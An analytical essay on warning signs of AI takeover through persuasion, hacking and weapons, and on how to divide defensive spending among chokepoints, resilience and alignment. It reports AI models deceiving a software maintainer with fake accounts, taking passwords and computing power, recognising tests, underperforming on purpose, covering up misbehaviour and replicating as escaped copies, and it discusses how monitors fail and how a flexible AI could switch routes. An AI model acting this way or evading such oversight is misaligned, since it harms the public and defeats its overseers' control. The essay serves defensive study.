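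A model may also behave well in tests of inclination because it recognises that it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether such recognition or better training explains why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. If the models recognised the tests, their improvement is weak evidence of how they would behave outside them.

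### Nine signs and their innocent explanations

| Route | Sign | What it may show | Innocent explanation | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | People make costly choices after talking to an AI | Capability | The advice was good, or they already wanted to | Repeat the trial with independent advice available |
| Persuasion | An official almost never overrules an AI adviser | Capability, or an attempt | The AI has become more accurate | Have people recheck past decisions without AI |
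| Persuasion | Users of one model start campaigning for AI autonomy | An attempt | They sincerely believe in it, or a company is lobbying | Compare them with similar people who use other models |
| Cyber | An AI completes long operations without help | Capability | Ordinary commercial progress | Test it against active defenders |
| Cyber | An AI takes passwords or computing power without permission | An attempt | A faulty test, or a human thief using AI | Cancel the passwords and save the records |
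| Cyber | Copies of an AI pay for their own computers | An attempt | An automated business that somebody authorised or forgot | Trace the owner and look for other copies |
| Weapons | A buyer's orders don't fit its stated business | An attempt | A startup has changed direction | Check the purpose with someone other than the buyer |
| Weapons | Someone wants laboratory access that their project doesn't need | An attempt | They are covering for a colleague | Pause access and ask the project's leader in person |
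| Weapons | An AI becomes able to issue or alter military orders | Capability, or an attempt | A planned upgrade or an exercise | Confirm through a separate channel who approved it |

### Persuasion: costly choices, captured officials and campaigns

Researchers could test for the kind of influence a takeover needs by asking participants to give up £1, £10 or £100 of their own pay, not just to sign a petition. An effect that stayed the same from £1 to £100 would be more worrying than a larger one that disappeared at £10.

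Developers already have part of the method they need. In research Google DeepMind (2026) described in March, some participants talked to an AI explicitly instructed to manipulate them, some to an AI without those instructions, and others to no AI at all. The researchers measured what participants believed and did, and how often the models tried to manipulate them, so the study covered both capability and inclination.

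Influence over an official is harder to measure, because officials should follow a good adviser. Suppose a minister used to overrule an AI on 10 per cent of its recommendations, and the AI now makes half as many mistakes. We should expect the minister to overrule it about 5 per cent of the time. If the figure has fallen to 0.5 per cent, the minister has probably stopped checking the recommendations.

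Airports test their security staff by adding images of fake weapons to X-ray scans. A ministry could mix a few deliberately bad recommendations in with the AI's real ones and withdraw any that officials accepted. This wouldn't show whether the AI had bad intentions. But a misaligned AI could later exploit officials who accept anything, so the habit is worth correcting even if today's AI is honest.

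Pressure for AI autonomy might include campaigns to give AI legal rights, remove off switches or loosen regulation. Many people support these things for their own reasons, and some of them may be right. A developer could test whether a new model is influencing users by randomly giving some the new model and others the old one, then asking both groups months later how much authority AI should have. If the new model's users wanted to give AI more authority, that might be because the new model was more useful. It would be more suspicious if the model often raised the subject unprompted, or if officials' views shifted much more than other people's.

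Even a careful assessment can leave out this kind of influence. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It did not cover AI nudging people to trust it more, regulate it less or grant it rights, according to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report* (2026). METR looked for rogue deployments, in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission, and those are closer to the cyber route.

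### Hacking: endurance, theft and survival

AI agents can already do long programming tasks without help. METR (2026) reported in June that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, which would take people weeks. Companies want to buy this ability, so its appearance alone is poor evidence of danger. Much better evidence would be an agent that keeps running while defenders are actively trying to stop it.

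Theft of passwords or computing power looks more like a takeover attempt, but Anthropic's four incidents had a partly innocent explanation. The test instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but somebody had connected the models to the real internet by mistake. Anthropic went further in a letter to Congress, attributing such incidents to the misconfiguration rather than to misaligned goals. It later backed away from the letter, according to a list of criticisms quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

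One way to tell an accident from an attempt is to look at what the AI does once it has good evidence that the target is real. METR's June report plots incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user wanted and by how deceptive it was. An agent that goes too far and then reports it may only need clearer limits, but an agent that hides the same overreach is much more worrying.

Finding such cases takes a lot of work. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of its models' work and missed the January incident. It then scanned 481 million and had Claude review the 9.2 million, or about 2 per cent, that the scan picked out. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly reassuring about obvious break-ins, but less so about a model that hides its behaviour, because the reviewer was from the same family of models.

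Whether escaped copies can sustain themselves depends on how fast they reproduce and how long they survive. If each copy survives 10 days on average and sets up a new one every 12 days, it produces only 0.83 replacements and the population shrinks. If it sets up a new one every 8 days, it produces 1.25 and the population grows. Defenders who find a copy should therefore try to learn both numbers. Shutting it down immediately might warn the others, but waiting gives them all more time to spread.

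### Weapons: orders, laboratories and commands

The signs of a weapons plot would probably look much the same whether an AI or a terrorist group was behind it, so suppliers and laboratories can use checks they already have. But if a plotter divides an order among ten suppliers, each request may look ordinary, and the suspicious pattern appears only when somebody compares the orders.

Laboratory access creates a similar problem if many customers submit their experiments remotely. Staff might know what each experiment involves but not what the results are for. A customer who won't explain may be protecting a trade secret.

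For weapons that already exist, the most important warning sign might be a government's public decision to let an AI pass on orders, or to shorten the time a person has to stop an order. The government might do this because it fears a rival's faster weapons, but the change would still remove an obstacle for any AI that later gained control of the system.

A lack of alerts is reassuring only if the monitoring was running. Anthropic runs filters that are supposed to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The lack of alerts from those conversations was therefore not evidence that they were safe.

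### Which risks developers have to measure

AI companies publish safety frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and explain what the companies will do if a model acquires them. Persuasion's place in these frameworks is unsettled. OpenAI's original framework listed it as one of four tracked risks, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

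OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk category in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI's recent models had by then reached "medium" risk for persuasion. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits tracking to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The company now deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

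OpenAI did not say in that announcement which criterion persuasion failed. The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable is a likely candidate, because persuasion is slow and most changes of opinion fade. But a slow process can still end in an irreversible loss of power, for example once an AI controls its own computers. A framework that applies only once harm is irreversible may therefore leave out the years when people could still prevent it.

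Mowshowitz criticized the change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objecting that persuasion had not even become one of OpenAI's research categories, which cover risks that don't yet qualify for tracking. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe suggested to Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now see persuasion as a matter for society and regulators. That view has some merit because a company can't observe most of what happens after a conversation, but it can still measure whether its model is getting better at persuading people.

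In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework as a "critical capability level", a point at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. The company has since described this level as exploratory.

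The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from April 2026, keeps manipulation under misuse and gives misalignment its own section, with levels for stealth, situational awareness, and automated AI research. A model that manipulates people for its own purposes doesn't fit neatly into either category. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the new version an improvement but criticises its reliance on the company's own judgement.

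Anthropic has not made persuasion a separate threshold. In the October 2024 version of its scaling policy, it wrote that it didn't yet understand persuasion well enough to make commitments about it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. A misaligned model could use persuasion, but assessing misalignment isn't the same as measuring how persuasive each new model is.

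The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI fills some of this gap. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have done so. Signatories must assess their most advanced models for harmful manipulation, including manipulation of large populations and of people who make high-stakes decisions. The code therefore commits OpenAI and Anthropic to assessing a risk that their own frameworks leave out.

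| Document | Persuasion | Hacking | Weapons | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Outside the framework | Tracked | Biological and chemical tracked, nuclear and radiological under research | Self-improvement tracked, long-range autonomy and self-replication under research |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Tracked as misuse | Tracked | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tracked | Stealth and automated AI research tracked |
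| Anthropic, August 2026 | Not a separate threat | Not a separate threat, though Anthropic tests for it elsewhere | Chemical and biological assessed | Misalignment and automated AI research assessed |
| EU code of practice | Assessment required | Assessment required | Assessment required | Assessment required |

Companies can also change how they respond when a model crosses these thresholds. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model with "High" capability, but it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protection. Critics quoted by Mowshowitz complain that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't provide enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. He may be right, but a threshold is less useful as a warning if nobody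 knows how the company will respond when a model crosses it.

### What a benchmark score can't tell us

TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* tries to connect such measurements directly to a takeover. In its scenario, an AI uses communication, social engineering and long-horizon planning to manipulate events. The site lists the dangerous capabilities the scenario requires and charts AI's progress on them over time. According to the site, takeovers like this become possible once AI has all of them.

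Combining the capabilities makes sense, because a persuasive AI that can't plan would struggle to manage a politician for years. But the evidence for the scenario is thin. None of the four sources listed for it measures how well AI persuades people. They are Anthropic's account of a hacking campaign, a news report of a remark by Vladimir Putin about AI and world power, and two theoretical papers.

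Even good scores wouldn't show whether the AI wants power, whether anyone in authority listens to it, or how strong the defences are. Two countries could use the same model and face very different risks because only one had let it run its ministries.

Scores can also be too high if a model cheats, or too low if it deliberately underperforms, which makes it look safer than it is. Persuasion is especially hard to score automatically. Kowal and colleagues consider simulated listeners too unrealistic to stand in for people's beliefs, and experiments with real people are expensive and raise ethical problems. Rising scores are a good reason to run better tests, but they are a poor estimate of how close a takeover is.

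### Would anyone notice if the risk were higher?

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February. It argued that the models probably couldn't do much harm in secret, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the damage from most other kinds of misalignment. Anthropic listed several ways this could be wrong, including that models might be better at acting covertly, or recognise its tests more often, than it believed.

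METR reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples left out of the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

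That last doubt is serious. Suppose an assessment like this finds "low" risk 90 per cent of the time when the risk is low and 60 per cent when it is high. Someone who started with a 20 per cent chance that the risk was high would still put it at about 14 per cent after reading the verdict. Reassurance based on limited capability is also temporary, because the next model may be more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as fairly lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

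METR had much more access for its next assessment, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by 15 July. If so, the company hadn't recognised the warning sign.

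Outsiders can't easily settle the matter. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable commercial motive, and perhaps a safety one too, but the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence that, by METR's account, often had several plausible interpretations.

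### When an AI changes route

Some warning signs apply to every route. AI that greatly speeds up AI research could soon improve at persuasion, hacking and weapons work at the same time, though faster research is also what AI companies are trying to achieve. A model that deliberately does badly on tests may be hiding any of these abilities, or it may only have misunderstood the instructions. Unexplained money and computing power are useful for almost any takeover plan, but they may also be the result of accounting errors.

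Tampering with records is probably the most important shared sign, because it can hide all the others. A programming agent may delete files just to tidy up, so investigators would need to know whether the deleted files recorded a forbidden action. METR's *Updates* warned in October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. The *Updates* also recommend that developers protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems. METR tested monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI for three weeks each and found several new weaknesses at both.

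A list of warning signs for one route can be misleading if the AI changes its plan. When Mythos 5's technical attacks failed in July, it turned to fake accounts and pressured a software maintainer. A monitor that looked only for technical attacks might have recorded the attempt as over just as the model began deceiving people. The same could happen in a slower takeover. An AI shut out of a company's network might use stolen money to hire staff, and if a supplier refused the staff's orders, it might go back to advising a minister.

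Each change of route could leave a weak sign with a different organisation. Suppose a security team finds stolen passwords, a bank notices an odd new company and a laboratory supplier receives a strange order. Suppose also that each sign is three times as likely when the threat is real than when it is not. An organisation that initially put the chance of a real threat at 1 per cent would raise it to about 3 per cent after seeing one sign, and might reasonably do nothing. Someone who saw all three would raise it to about 21 per cent if the signs were independent. They may not be, because one disorganised but honest startup could explain both the company and the order. A payment linking that startup to the stolen passwords would be much harder to explain innocently.

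## How to divide defensive effort among the routes

Comparing supplier records, hunting for intruders and protecting courts all cost money, and no government can pay for everything. Chokepoint defence protects the few places an attack must pass through, such as the companies that sell synthetic DNA. Diffuse defence spreads protection over a whole population or many institutions, as vaccination does. Chokepoint defence seems better value because there is less to guard, but an attacker who gets past a chokepoint may meet no other obstacle.

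### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers have tested DNA sales more thoroughly than most other chokepoints. Laboratories order DNA online, and many sellers check each order against a list of dangerous sequences and verify the customer's identity. IFP, an American think tank, considers DNA sales the most valuable chokepoint against engineered pandemics. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA or RNA, and only a few companies supply complex genes.

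DNA sellers have often screened orders poorly. Miller (2026) reports in *AI Bioweapons* that when MIT researchers ordered DNA from the 1918 flu virus, 36 of 38 companies shipped it. ARI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) cites an estimate that a fifth of all orders still go unscreened.

AI has made screening harder, because it can redesign a dangerous protein so that it no longer resembles anything on the list. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), existing screening software did not reliably catch such variants, but revised versions did much better. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four of the revised programs. Two reliably recognised even short pieces of AI-redesigned sequences, and upgrades improved the other two. So updates can keep the software effective, at least for now, and the bigger problem is getting every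 seller to use it.

On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a stricter policy on screening synthetic DNA. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who takes federal money for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. NIST, a government agency, will test the screening, and new machines must refuse any job that the software hasn't authorised. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, but it doesn't cover laboratories that use only private money. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, adds that the policy leaves out machines already in use, and that NIST may not get enough money to enforce it.

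Screening can work without covering every seller. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* sets a target of more than 80 per cent of companies screening their orders and customers, with 90 per cent of providers recognising dangerous orders in realistic tests. Suppose a plot needs five orders and picks its suppliers at random. If meeting those targets gave each order an independent 72 per cent chance of being caught (0.8 × 0.9), all five would get through about 0.2 per cent of the time (0.28⁵). A buyer who knew which companies didn't screen would face almost no risk, so IFP wants to keep that information uncertain.

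### Moonshot's filtered model

Developers can also try to keep a dangerous skill out of a model. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model. Moonshot had not set out to teach its models to hack. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), they learned to do so from security material in the general training data and security tasks in later training. Moonshot removed both, kept the ordinary programming tasks, and compared the result with a version trained with both left in.

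In the test, each model had to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, within three attempts. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the filtered one on 81.0 per cent. The previous model, Kimi K3, succeeded on 33.3 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

The filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but it removed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. It also had no effect on rival models. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which is also open-weight, scored 85.7 per cent, so a criminal who wanted a slightly better model for hacking could download that instead.

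Moonshot had the modest aim of not extending "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company says closed models remain ahead. It also argues that open models help organisations inspect their own old software, which means a filter takes some ability away from defenders too.

AISI had better results when it removed dangerous material from the training data of protein models. Hacking knowledge is probably harder to filter out because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming knowledge, such as how to work out why a program crashes.

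### Weights, computers and warheads

Model weights are a natural place to concentrate defense because only a few companies have the strongest models. Securing them could stop a criminal from stealing a model, or a model from copying itself elsewhere. It is useless for weights that a developer has already published, since nobody can recall them. It also gives limited protection against a misaligned model working inside the company, and METR found new weaknesses when it tested the monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

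Computing power is another chokepoint, since advanced chips come from very few manufacturers and large data centres are hard to hide. But chip controls can fail. Constantin reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. If the accusation is true, a well-known company got around a control that the US government was trying hard to enforce. An AI could also steal time on legally bought computers.

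Human custody of nuclear weapons has a much longer record, and a fairly good one. Nobody is known to have detonated a stolen nuclear weapon. In 2007, however, an American bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear warheads across the country, and the air force took about 36 hours to notice they were missing. In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Keeping that promise requires no new technology and costs very little, but it binds only two countries and doesn't address how much those humans may rely on an AI's advice.

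### Defences spread across a whole society

Diffuse defences depend on thousands of separate decisions. In May 2017, a self-spreading program called WannaCry disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had released an effective fix two months earlier, but the infected organisations had not installed it or were using versions of Windows too old for it.

Efforts to make the public harder to manipulate have shown small effects. In a 2022 study, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues ran short videos about common manipulation techniques as YouTube advertisements. Viewers questioned within a day were about 5 per cent better at recognising the techniques. Such advertisements are cheap and could reach millions, but recognising a technique in a quiz is much easier than doubting an assistant that has given good advice for years.

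The value of independent media is hard to study by experiment, but bribery records from Peru provide an unusual measure of it. In the 1990s, the intelligence chief Vladimiro Montesinos bribed judges, politicians and the owners of television channels, and kept careful records. The economists John McMillan and Pablo Zoido found from these records that a typical television owner received about a hundred times as much as a typical politician. Montesinos evidently thought television was the check most likely to bring the government down.

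Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's intelligence chief, hadn't bothered to bribe Canal N, a small cable channel. In September 2000 it broadcast a video of him paying a congressman to change sides, and the government collapsed within about two months. One independent channel was enough to bring it down, but only because somebody had leaked the video and the public still had other ways to put pressure on the government.

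### Persuasion has chokepoints too

Persuasion can have chokepoints, just as bombs do in the rare materials they need, even though an argument can come from anywhere. In the Peruvian case, Montesinos could silence most of the country's television by paying a few owners, so protecting those owners from bribery would have protected millions of viewers. Matching weapons with chokepoint defence and persuasion with diffuse defence is therefore too simple.

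| Route | Chokepoints | Diffuse defences |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion-led | AI developers, large platforms, a few senior officials | Independent media, courts, a public that checks claims |
| Cyber-led | Model weights, data centres, suppliers of common software | Updates and backups in every hospital and company |
| Weapons-led | DNA sellers, custodians of existing weapons | Vaccines, hospital capacity, monitoring for outbreaks |

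AI developers are probably the most important chokepoint for persuasion, because changing one popular assistant affects all its users at once. There is some evidence that such changes work. Google made a later version of Gemini 2.5 much less willing to argue for extreme positions, and Costello and colleagues found that instructing models to be accurate made them much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. Neither result shows that a developer could stop a misaligned model that was hiding its intentions. OpenAI has stopped tracking persuasion in its safety framework, so it is guarding this chokepoint less than it could.

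Senior officials are a chokepoint for an AI that wants influence over one government. A rule requiring ministers to consult a human adviser and a second, unrelated AI before making an irreversible decision would cover only a few dozen people. The second AI might share the first one's faults, and a minister in a hurry might treat the consultation as a formality, but the rule would cost far less than teaching a whole population to resist manipulation.

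Defending against weapons and hacking takes more than a few safeguards. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by 王, considers DNA screening necessary but only one of many tools. She also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether a disease came from an AI, a terrorist or an animal.

### Splitting a budget of ten

An invented example shows how the two kinds of defence compete for money. It has two routes, each with a 4 per cent chance of leading to a takeover if nobody spends anything. Defenders can protect one route at a chokepoint and the other only diffusely. Spending *x* units on a route reduces its risk to:

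4% × e^(−kx)

Here k measures how effective the spending is, and it is 0.5 for the chokepoint and 0.1 for diffuse defence. The total budget is 10 units. Each unit removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, so returns diminish.

If defenders want the lowest total risk, they should put each unit of spending where it removes the most risk. At first, chokepoint spending removes 2 percentage points per unit (0.5 × 4), compared with 0.4 for diffuse spending. The chokepoint therefore gets all the money until its risk has fallen to 0.8 per cent, when the two rates are equal, which takes about 3.2 units (ln 5 / 0.5). Keeping the rates equal after that requires giving five-sixths of the remaining money to diffuse defence, so the chokepoint ends up with about 4.35 units and diffuse defence with about 5.65.

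| Chokepoint and diffuse spending | Risk on the chokepoint route | Risk on the diffuse route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.03% | 4.00% | 4.03% |
| 5 and 5 | 0.33% | 2.43% | 2.75% |
| 4.35 and 5.65 | 0.45% | 2.27% | 2.73% |
| 1.67 and 8.33 | 1.74% | 1.74% | 3.48% |
| 0 and 10 | 4.00% | 1.47% | 5.47% |

The best split changes if the AI can see the defences and take the easier route, because only the higher of the two risks then matters. With the 4.35 to 5.65 split, the AI would choose the diffuse route and have a 2.27 per cent chance of success. Defenders do better by moving money to the diffuse route until both routes are equally hard. Diffuse spending is only a fifth as effective, so that route needs five times as much money. The best split is therefore about 1.67 to 8.33, which lowers the AI's chance of success to 1.74 per cent on either route.

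So a highly effective defence can deserve less money when the attacker is flexible, because a small amount is enough to make the attacker switch to another route. Mythos 5 behaved somewhat like a flexible attacker when it tried to deceive a software maintainer after its technical attacks failed. A real AI would probably fall between the two cases, since it might misjudge the defences or be much better at hacking than at anything else.

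The equal starting risks are also invented. Barnes's rough estimate for persuasion can't replace them because it doesn't compare the routes. If the diffuse route started at 0.4 per cent instead of 4, the chokepoint should get about 8.2 of the 10 units to minimise total risk, but only about 5.5 if the attacker takes the weakest route.

### When nobody knows how well a defence works

Nobody has measured k for any of these defences. To see how this matters, suppose k for the chokepoint is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, so that the average is still 0.5.

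For defenders minimising total risk, the chokepoint's share of the budget falls from 4.35 to about 3.6 units. Extra spending there is wasteful if the chokepoint works very well, because a few units have already removed nearly all the risk, and is no better than spending on diffuse defence if it works badly.

If the attacker takes the weakest route, uncertainty has the opposite effect and raises the chokepoint's share from 1.67 to 5 units. The extra units guard against the chokepoint turning out to be weak. With only 1.67 units, its route would then be almost undefended, and the AI would take it.

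Uncertainty about k also makes testing valuable. With an even split, the flexible attacker has a 2.43 per cent chance of success. If defenders learned k before spending anything, they could adjust the split, and the average chance would fall to about 2.03 per cent. Without that knowledge, they would need a budget of about 13.6 units to achieve the same reduction. Tests such as MIT's DNA orders might therefore be among the best purchases, provided that somebody acts on the results.

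### What 272 experts ranked

Expert surveys are one possible source for the starting risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026) covers more of these risks than most surveys do. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

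They considered 24 risks over five years. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These were the five risks with the highest average severity if companies and governments took no new precautions:

| Risk | Average severity (out of 5) | Chance of catastrophe | Relation to the three routes |
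|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | Covers all three |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | Makes any of them more likely |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | Combines two, with humans using AI as a tool |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | Could result from any of them |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Covers errors that AI spreads unintentionally |

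These results don't support a ranking of the routes. Hacking and weapons share a category, while persuasion is split across several. Deliberate influence campaigns by people have their own category, an AI's persuasive skill counts as a dangerous capability, and misalignment has another category. An AI that helped someone make a bioweapon could belong in two categories. The five averages also differ by only 0.05 points.

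The experts thought affordable precautions would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 12 per cent for dangerous capabilities, 12 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks, and 11 per cent for power centralisation. But they didn't say which precautions they had in mind, so the study provides no estimate of k. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than other experts.

The study is more useful for deciding who should act. The experts considered AI users and the wider public the most vulnerable, but gave most of the responsibility to governments and the developers of general-purpose AI. One expert compared the problem to social media, where individuals share false stories but platforms are "the best point of intervention". This supports looking for chokepoints even when defending against persuasion.

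### Chokepoints, resilience or alignment first

The case for securing chokepoints first is that it can be done quickly and doesn't require millions of people to change their habits. It can also attract unusually broad support. In GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*, biologists, AI developers and people with very different views on AI policy jointly ask legislators to make DNA screening compulsory. A fifth of orders are still unscreened, so more money for screening would probably still make a difference.

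Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected defence and should become central. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, which would make it hard to restrict dangerous abilities to a few trusted groups. They also think people and organisations change more slowly than technology, so institutions can provide stability while they adapt.

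Others have made similar arguments. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) contrasts the usual focus on controlling models with efforts to avoid, withstand and repair the harm those models cause. Experts surveyed for the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026) called for institutions to lead this work, since individuals can do little about systems that surround them.

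Institutional caution can be a defence. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* gives the example of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Experience like this makes hospitals slower to trust the next system. An AI trying to take over decisions one department at a time would face the same caution, though years of good performance could weaken it.

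A neglected defence doesn't necessarily deserve money, because people may have had good reasons to neglect it. In the invented example, though, once the chokepoint has received its first 3.2 units, diffuse defence gets most of each extra unit. Supporters of chokepoints and of resilience may therefore disagree more about how much has already gone into each defence than about how well it works. Timing is a harder question. Courts and newspapers take decades to become trustworthy, so Kapoor and colleagues' case is much weaker if a dangerous AI arrives in two years.

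Alignment, meaning work to make an AI pursue the goals people intend, is an attractive first priority because it covers every route. If two routes carry equal risk, a unit of effort spent on alignment at the start needs to be only half as effective on each route as a chokepoint defence is on the one route it protects. With three equally risky routes, it needs to be only a third as effective. An AI also can't get around alignment by switching routes, because a well-aligned AI wouldn't be looking for a route to takeover.

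But the protection from alignment can fail on every route at once, and nobody can yet measure it well. METR's reviewers, for example, attributed the low risk from Anthropic's models mainly to their limited capabilities. Alignment work at careful companies also doesn't protect anyone from a careless company or from people who retrain an open-weight model. These problems are good reasons to fund other defences too, but they do little to justify delaying alignment work, because no other defence reduces an AI's desire to attack.

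### The price of defence

Some of the drawbacks are practical. DNA sellers that screen orders have to compete with sellers that don't, and scientists may have to wait longer for supplies. Sellers under the new American policy must also keep customer records for at least eight years and report suspicious orders, which reduces privacy, though only for a fairly small group of buyers. Restricting strong models to trusted companies makes those companies more powerful.

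Defending against persuasion threatens much more basic freedoms, because the dangerous material is speech. In March 2022, Russia made spreading "false information" about its army punishable by up to 15 years in prison, and used the law against people who described the war in Ukraine accurately. Singapore's 2019 law is much milder and mostly requires people to publish corrections. But ministers decide what is false, and they first used the law against a member of an opposition party. A government that feared AI manipulation could pass either kind of law and sincerely believe it was protecting democracy.

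Surveillance would be just as tempting, since a trusted adviser persuades people in private conversations. The detector in the earlier example wrongly flagged 1 per cent of honest accounts, so in a country with 50 million accounts it would flag about 500,000 honest people. Many of them might stop discussing politics, which would weaken the public debate the detector was meant to protect.

Such a system could also help a takeover. An office that reads private messages and decides which opinions count as manipulation would need AI to handle the volume, and a misaligned AI in that position could silence the people most likely to expose it. In the invented example, this would make k negative, so more spending would increase the risk.

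Rules for AI systems and officials can avoid most of this. Governments could require developers to test their models for manipulation and make chatbots identify themselves as AI. They could also keep records of which official decisions an AI drafted, and require ministers to consult a second source. None of these rules requires anyone to judge a citizen's opinions. But they would slow governments down, and a leader who feared falling behind a rival would be tempted to drop them.
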